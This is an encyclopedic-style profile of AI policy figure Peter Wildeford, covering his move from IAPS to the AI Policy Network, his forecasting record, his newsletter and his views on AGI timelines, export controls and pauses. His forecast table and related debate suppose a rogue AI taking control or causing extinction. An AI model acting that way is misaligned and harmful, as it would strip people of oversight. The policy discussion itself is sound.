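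The new leadership had more government experience. Marron had worked at the White House National Security Council and the State Department. Leigh Nolan, whom the institute later appointed Policy Director, had 14 years of national security experience in government, according to IAPS's *Leigh Nolan Appointed as Policy Director*.

### Leaving Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities planned to make IAPS a fully separate organisation in 2026. Its staff said both organisations thought they could have more impact apart for several reasons, including their different needs for operational support. Preparing for the separation, along with changing US legal requirements, created extra work for Rethink Priorities' operations staff.

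A forum member asked why Rethink Priorities was starting another AI team just as it gave one up. Staff replied that plenty of useful AI work had little to do with policy in Washington, and that Rethink Priorities might be better suited to incubating new groups and exploring new research questions. The new team started very small. Rethink Priorities expected to spend about $25,000 on it in 2025 and wanted another $525,000 to run it through 2026.

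The exact date of the separation is unclear. In April 2026 an IAPS page still listed Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor, so the separation probably happened later that year, unless the page was out of date.

Wildeford most likely left his post as Chief Strategy Officer of IAPS in the first months of 2026 and did not hold it alongside his job at the AI Policy Network for long, if at all. He was still in the IAPS post at the end of 2025. The notes to an episode published on 29 April, Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology (with Peter Wildeford)* (2026), call him Head of Policy at the AI Policy Network. A 2026 fundraising page for the network's sister organisation, Manifund's *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education*, describes his IAPS role as one he "previously" held. IAPS's staff profile, *Peter Wildeford*, still listed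 him as Chief Strategy Officer in June 2026, but it was probably out of date. He was still at the network in November.

### The AI Policy Network

Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Network to lobby for federal policies that prepare the US for AGI and more powerful systems after it. The group is mainly concerned that people could lose control of such systems. It wants Congress to require better security at data centres and more openness from AI developers.

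Much of the AI Policy Network's work happens in private. In a 2025 fundraising appeal, *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, chief operating officer Jeff Starr told donors that the network had held more than two dozen private events with key members of Congress over the previous year. Most were dinners, and about half were with each party. Starr thought the network was unusual in combining this access with frank talk about AGI.

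The network can lobby more freely than IAPS could because of its legal form. IAPS operated under Rethink Priorities, a 501(c)(3) charity, and US tax law limits how much such charities can lobby. The network is a 501(c)(4) organisation, which can make lobbying its main activity, but its donors generally can't deduct their gifts from their taxes. That may be one reason it was short of money. It needed $1.17 million for 2025, and when Starr made the appeal it had received $629,000 and had pledges of $125,000, all from individuals. One donor, Jesse Richardson, then gave the full $100,000 Starr was asking for.

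Colson also runs the AI Policy Institute, a 501(c)(3) charity that conducts opinion polls and educates lawmakers and the public. Wildeford is Head of Policy there too and oversees its policy research. The similar names are easy to confuse:

| | IAPS | AI Policy Network | AI Policy Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Policy research and briefings | Lobbying Congress | Polling, education and media work |
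| Legal form | Part of a 501(c)(3) charity, with separation planned for 2026 | 501(c)(4) | 501(c)(3) |
| Known funders | Open Philanthropy | Individual donors | Survival and Flourishing Fund, individual donors |
| Wildeford's title | Chief Advisory Executive, then Chief Strategy Officer | Head of Policy | Head of Policy |

Of Colson's two groups, the institute has the larger budget, at $3.87 million for 2026. It had raised about $2.3 million over the previous 12 months. Manifund lists $1.635 million in grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk.

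The network registered to lobby in April 2025. Legis1, a website that covers lobbying, counted $349,000 in reported spending over the first three quarters of that year. Of that, $264,000 was for the network's own lobbying and $85,000 for an outside firm, Skyline Capitol. The network asked for testing of advanced AI, rules on who is liable for harm, and measures to stop dangerous models from spreading. It also wanted defence and intelligence agencies to prepare for AGI.

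Legis1 links this agenda to two bills, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The second would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI systems. Legis1 says only that the network's advocacy "aligns" with them, a weaker connection than IAPS claims with the chip bills.

More boldly, the institute claims substantial credit for much of the change in how Congress discusses AI. It says that very few people there were discussing AGI or loss of control at the start of 2025, and that more than 30 members have since discussed these subjects publicly without dismissing them. Its president, Mark Beall, did testify to Congress about superintelligence, but AI also improved a great deal over the same period, and members may have noticed that for themselves.

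Wildeford's new job is at a lobbying group, the AI Policy Network, which has to take policy ideas further than think tanks often do. A think tank can publish several ways to prevent chip smuggling and let officials choose, but a lobbying group has to pick one with a chance of passing, draft it as legislation, and find members of Congress who will support it. The network advertised for a *Vice President of Government Affairs* to turn its research into bill language and amendments, prepare witnesses for hearings, and track committee schedules.

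IAPS also briefed officials and proposed measures for bills, so the difference is one of degree. Lobbying gives Wildeford a more direct way to change the law, but it also gives readers more reason to be cautious about the network's research, because the organisation has already decided what it wants Congress to do. He was already interested in politics in 2023, when he said that giving to political candidates could plausibly do more good than giving to some of the groups on his donation list, but that the rules for 501(c)(3) charities made him unwilling to ask for such donations.

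He also looks for new policy ideas as a mentor at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced supervisors. On his MATS page, *Peter Wildeford*, he says he leads policy development at the network and wants help preparing for future "policy windows", times when governments are ready to act. He offers one to two hours of individual meetings a week and prefers fellows who can come to Washington and write for busy people.

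One of his sample projects starts from a hypothetical in which the president is extremely worried about superintelligence and has called the heads of the AI companies to an emergency meeting. The fellow picks two or three questions the president might ask, such as how far ahead China really is or what anyone could verify within 30 days, and answers each with a best guess and a confidence level. The fellow then checks the answers for weaknesses and writes them up as a decision memo and a single page of options.

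Another project he suggests is about investigating AI accidents. After a plane crash, the wreckage must by law be preserved, and federal investigators can demand evidence. Wildeford points out that if an AI system goes rogue, investigators depend on the company they are investigating to cooperate. A fellow would study the powers of the aviation and chemical safety agencies and work out what a similar law for AI would look like. He also suggests work on a government strategy for protecting AI models from theft by foreign states, and on rules that would turn technical methods for monitoring and containing AI into legal requirements.

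## Forecasting, The Power Law and his public views on AI

Wildeford's work as a forecaster is similar to the memo for the imaginary president, with its best guess and confidence level for each answer. For years he has given probabilities for future events on sites such as Metaculus, which scores people on their accuracy. In 2023 he called this a serious hobby that people "for some reason" paid him for, and Metaculus was one of those paying.

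### How forecasters are scored

The simplest measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Lower scores are better. If someone gives an event a 34% chance, the score is 0.12 if it doesn't happen (0.34 squared) and 0.44 if it does (0.66 squared). A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

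A single score means little, since events with a 34% chance should happen about a third of the time. Averages can also mislead if people choose their own questions. A forecaster who gives 34% to events that happen 34% of the time averages 0.22, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Another who chooses only events that happen 5% of the time, and always answers 5%, averages less than 0.05 without being any more skilful.

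A fair ranking therefore has to compare people on the same questions. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*, Metaculus awards points partly for accuracy and partly for how a forecast compares with other people's. It has also recruited about two dozen "Pro Forecasters" from the top 2% of its users. Wildeford was probably one of them, since the site paid him.

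His old website listed him in the top 100 on Metaculus and on Forecast, a similar app. Reletter's directory entry for *The Power Law*, from about March 2026, calls him a "globally ranked top 20 PvP forecaster". "PvP" is a gaming term for "player versus player", so this most likely refers to a Metaculus ranking of forecasters against one another. The entry doesn't name the site or the period, and a top-20 place for one year would be less impressive than one held over several. In January 2026 he said he had been in the top 1% every year since 2022. All of these descriptions are his own.

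Wildeford's best-documented single forecasting success came in March 2021, when the container ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal. His forecast of when the canal would clear was better than most, and he made triple-digit percentage returns betting on it in a prediction market. The hosts of Global Guessing, whose own forecast had gone badly, made him the first guest on their podcast about elite forecasters.

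That was a question about the following days or weeks. There is good evidence that some people are consistently better than others at short-range questions about politics and economics, but little evidence that the skill extends to technical subjects like AI or to events decades away. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published on their website. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but nobody has a set of similar cases for an AI catastrophe, so forecasters have to choose a comparison by intuition.

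Wildeford's strategy is another reason for caution about his forecasting record. In September 2025 he published a post about his "award-winning" method titled "Nothing Ever Happens", a forecasters' joke that dramatic events usually don't happen. Expecting the status quo to continue is a good way to win forecasting contests, but people disagree about whether it will continue with AI, so a good record earned that way may be weak evidence of who is right.

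### Elections, software and institutions

He also forecast elections at the Open Model Project, which aimed to make election forecasting more transparent and let the public help build the models. His forum profile lists elections and geopolitics, but not AI, as his specialities as a professional forecaster.

He wrote a free software library for this kind of work. Squiggle is a small programming language for estimates that are ranges, such as "between 10 and 50", instead of single numbers. Wildeford liked it but wanted to use it alongside the statistics tools available in Python, a more common language. In October 2022 he released his own version, which he described in *Announcing Squigglepy, a Python package for Squiggle*. It can also:

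- combine several people's forecasts by averaging their odds geometrically (10% and 50% become 25%, not 30%);
- apply Laplace's rule, a way to estimate the chance of something that may never have happened (after ten years without an event, the chance for the next year is 1 in 12);
- work out how much to bet with the Kelly formula (someone 60% sure of winning an even-money bet should stake 20% of their money).

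Despite this enthusiasm, Wildeford said in July 2023 that he was "surprisingly unsure" where forecasting was useful. Institutions rarely let forecasts affect their decisions. He thought the hard part was asking the right questions in advance, and that many proposed systems were expensive, overengineered and too focused on the forecasts themselves. Still, he thought people should put numbers on their views, and that society should judge experts by their accuracy rather than their skill with the media.

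### The numbers from 2023

In the same thread, a forum member asked when he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Wildeford found the term too vague to forecast, so he used "minimal menace" AI instead, a term he took from the researcher Caroline Jeanmaire for AI that could autonomously cause an existential catastrophe. He gave it a 5% chance of arriving before 2035, 20% before 2041, 50% before 2054 and 80% before 2400. These figures allowed for possible disruption by war, regulation or some other catastrophe.

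He also gave a "very tentative" forecast for the world at the end of 2100:

| State of the world in 2100 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Broadly like today, with no existential disaster or explosive economic growth | 73% |
| A rogue AI in control | 9% |
| Good for humans, but with some other moral disaster, such as widespread factory farming or abuse of digital minds | 6% |
| Aligned AI and a really great future | 5% |
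| A dictatorship that someone established using AI | 4% |
| Humans extinct because of a rogue AI | 1% |
| Humans extinct for any other reason | 2% |

He used "broadly like today" to mean that 2100 would resemble 2023 as much as 2023 resembled 1946, which leaves room for inventions as important as the computer.

Wildeford gave a 50% chance that AI capable of ending civilisation would exist by 2054, and a 73% chance that the world would still look familiar in 2100. Together, these forecasts imply at least a 23% chance that people would build such AI and then live alongside it for about half a century without either disaster or an economic explosion. He still gave a 28% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe within 100 years if minimal menace AI arrived by 2070.

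Greg Colbourn, an advocate for a global moratorium on AGI who thought AGI would probably lead to doom, found this hard to believe. He asked what the surviving humans would be doing in a world controlled by a rogue AI. Perhaps the AI would need decades to kill everyone, or it might share some human values, or its abilities might be limited enough to leave people some economic role. He considered such a world an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. He also asked whether the low figure for extinction meant that Wildeford expected people to solve alignment or expected it to happen by default.

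His other, stronger objection was to the dates. After GPT-4, he saw little reason to think AGI needed any further "secret sauce" beyond more computing power and data, and he thought a training run with 100 times GPT-4's computing power was possible within 6 to 12 months. He thought a 5% chance before 2035 implied that something else was missing, and he asked what it was.

They also disagreed about the moratorium. Wildeford guessed that it was politically impossible, though campaigning for it might draw attention to AI safety and make other requests look moderate. He was unsure it was a good idea even if it could happen, because chips would keep improving during the pause and developers could use them all at once when it ended, making AI progress more sudden and harder to control. Colbourn replied that the moratorium should be indefinite, ending only when the world agreed that alignment was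 solved. That would address Wildeford's worry only if every country kept to the agreement, since a country that left early would have all the extra computing power.

### How the dates have aged

By 2026 Wildeford's dates looked late. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the average Metaculus forecast in February 2026 as a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In 2023 Wildeford had given minimal menace AI a 5% chance of arriving before 2035. The comparison isn't exact, because an AI could meet Metaculus's four conditions for AGI without being able to cause a catastrophe alone, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

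In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development within a few years. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group's forecasters judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, something due after 24 months in the scenario would take about 27 to 34 months.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists reasons forecasts moved, including rapid growth in AI revenue and an OpenAI breakthrough in mathematics. It also covers counterevidence, such as AI's continuing difficulty running a business.

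None of this settles Wildeford's 5% forecast, which would score 0.0025 if minimal menace AI hasn't arrived by 2035 and 0.90 if it has. Even in 2035, forecasters would have to agree on what counts as minimal menace AI, and he complained in 2023 that the lack of such criteria was holding back his thinking. But 5% now looks too low, and Colbourn's question about what was missing looks like a good one.

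Wildeford had warned that his numbers might change soon. His later writing is harder to compare with them because much of it is about direction rather than dates. In September 2025, for example, he told readers that anyone who wasn't "at least a little doomy" about AI wasn't paying attention. That remark is consistent with his 2023 estimates, which already gave a total of 10% to control or extinction by a rogue AI.

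### The Power Law

He wrote that line in The Power Law, his free newsletter. He previously had a personal blog called Pasteur's Cube, where his 2022 posts included "Human survival is a policy choice" and one on why the chance of accidental nuclear war had been falling. He also sent out a newsletter of links.

The Power Law had published 61 issues by about March 2026. Reletter lists it as twice weekly, but it published eight posts in seven weeks in August and September 2025, and fewer that winter. If it averaged roughly one issue a week, it would have started around the beginning of 2025 or somewhat earlier.

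The directory lists two co-authors, both researchers at IAPS. Oscar Delaney previously worked in biosecurity and quantitative trading. Erich Grunewald wrote mostly about chips, including an explainer on how they are made, and left to start a blog on computing with colleagues. He came back as a guest to argue for paying whistleblowers who report export violations.

Public like counts give a rough idea of what readers wanted. Wildeford's post on what would follow the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had 142 likes, his review of GPT-5 had 119, and the explainer on chips had 23. Other posts covered jobs in AI policy and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and one, written with Jeanmaire, was a template for a quarterly review.

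In *GPT-5*, his August 2025 review of the model, Wildeford compared a big model release to Groundhog Day, when forecasters come out to announce whether winter will continue. He went through what each earlier version had added: GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could follow some instructions, and GPT-4 could pass a bar exam and help with programming. He thought GPT-5 was only a small advance in intelligence but a big improvement for ordinary users, who were the source of revenue.

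This was a reasonable description of the product, but version numbers are a poor measure of progress. OpenAI had released several stronger models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-5 was a small step from the most recent of them but a large one from GPT-4. A reader who took the review as a sign that AI was slowing down would have been surprised by AI progress in 2026.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

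In another post, "Should the US do a Manhattan Project for AGI?", Wildeford put the chance of such a project at 34% and argued against it. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the project the first recommendation in its annual report. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* says that every AI policy researcher's phone apparently lit up at once in response.

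Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more confident than Wildeford that it would happen. In "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, arguing that "no startup can handle superintelligence". He gave no probability. If he meant 90%, his Brier score would be 0.01 if the project happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, compared with 0.44 and 0.12 for Wildeford.

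A supporter of the project could point to a tension in Wildeford's views. He wants the US to stay ahead of China in AI, partly to have something to bargain with, and a crash programme is one way to stay ahead. The best answer is probably that export controls slow a rival without making the technology arrive sooner, whereas a national project would speed up the thing he is worried about. That answer is weaker if private companies are already going as fast as they can.

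### Chips and China

In August 2025, Wildeford (2025) argued in *The Power Law* that neither Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, nor Huawei, which makes AI chips, was defeating US export controls, and that loosening the controls would give up an American advantage.

The government loosened them anyway. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* describes how the Trump administration again allowed sales of two Nvidia chips to China, the H20 and later the more powerful H200, with the US government taking a share of the revenue. Supporters said these chips were out of date and that it was better to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software than to push them towards Huawei.

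Another objection is that the controls don't achieve much. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that used better memory management and synthetic data to release a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its US rivals. But Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. American companies can also copy efficiency tricks and then run them on more chips, so the controls may still make a difference even though DeepSeek's success shows that they don't stop China.

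One challenge came from *AlesZiegler's Quick takes*, a thread on the EA Forum. AlesZiegler, who was also worried about superintelligence, argued that if it is close, the world needs an immediate international pause. The US and China would have to trust each other to agree on one, so AlesZiegler thought the US should ease its chip controls.

Wildeford replied in 2026 that this had the order wrong, because countries disarm as part of a treaty, not before it. He argued that China would agree to a pause only if the alternative was a race it was losing, and that with equal computing power it would have no reason to agree. He added that the diplomatic cost of the controls was "already priced in" after several years, so easing them would give up the advantage without restoring trust. He also saw nothing unusual in refusing to sell technology with military uses to a rival, and compared chips to F-35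 fighter jets and rocket components.

AlesZiegler answered that neither the Biden nor the Trump administration had wanted a pause, so nobody was using the leverage to get one. In AlesZiegler's view, the US already had plenty of leverage, but trust was scarce. Lifting a hostile measure would restore some trust, if not all of it, just as markets partly recovered when Trump partly reversed his tariffs. AlesZiegler also argued that chips were more like oil or steel than fighter jets, because most of their uses are civilian.

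Wildeford is more convincing about the order of events. If China values easier access to chips, the US should get something in return for it. But his claim that the harm from the controls has already been done is doubtful, because a restriction can keep causing resentment while it lasts. His argument also depends on the US government eventually being willing to trade the controls for a pause. Still, he treats a cooperative pause as worth preparing for, a more favorable view than he took of a moratorium in 2023.

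### Elections and animals

Wildeford has supported a politician as well as particular bills. In 2026 he urged forum readers to help Alex Bores win a close congressional primary in New York. Bores had fought for the state's RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for developers of the most advanced AI, and was willing to make AI safety his main issue in Congress. Wildeford had met him several times and vouched for his understanding of AI safety. He suggested that readers search LinkedIn and Facebook for friends in the district. In 2023, by contrast, he had avoided asking for donations to candidates. It is unclear how much one new member out of 435 can do, though few members of Congress know the subject well.

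Wildeford still cared about animal welfare, and he also recommended Bores for being a vegetarian who cares about animals. When forum users debated whether AGI that goes well for humans would also go well for animals, he took a middle position. He thought rapid growth might make factory farming uneconomic, especially in a digital or spacefaring society. But he worried that developers would align AI with the human values of 2025, most of which leave animals out. He gave this outcome a 6% chance in his forecast for 2100.

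### Neither a bubble nor a normal technology

In an April 2026 Future of Life Institute interview, *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology*, he argued that AI is neither a bubble nor a normal technology. The interview covered benchmark trends, slow adoption, unemployment, productivity and hacking.

He was well versed in the case for a bubble, having written in September 2025 about the $100 billion deals between OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle, and about vendor financing, in which a supplier funds its customer's purchases. For example, a chip company might invest in an AI developer, which then spends the money on that company's chips. He thought such deals were turning the S&P 500, the main US share index, into a giant bet on AGI. Even if AI is as important as Wildeford thinks, investors could still lose a lot of money on it, as many did on railways and the early internet.

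The phrase "normal technology" comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They mean that AI will change society over decades, because businesses and institutions take a long time to adopt new tools and reorganise around them, and that people can remain in control throughout. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the phrase doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

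Slow adoption offers less protection against hacking, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a hospital or a bank to reorganise before using AI against it. Defenders still have to install every fix, and institutions that are slow to adopt new tools will probably be slow to do that too. The podcast spent about a quarter of an hour on the security implications of Mythos, an Anthropic model.

Wildeford has also made these arguments on *The Daily Show*, to a much larger audience than podcast listeners. He later explained that the comedian Ronny Chieng had part of a script and improvised the rest. Wildeford had no script and didn't know what was in Chieng's, but he could adapt because they did many takes. He has said he is far better at giving opinions in writing than in conversation, and "10x smarter" with internet access.
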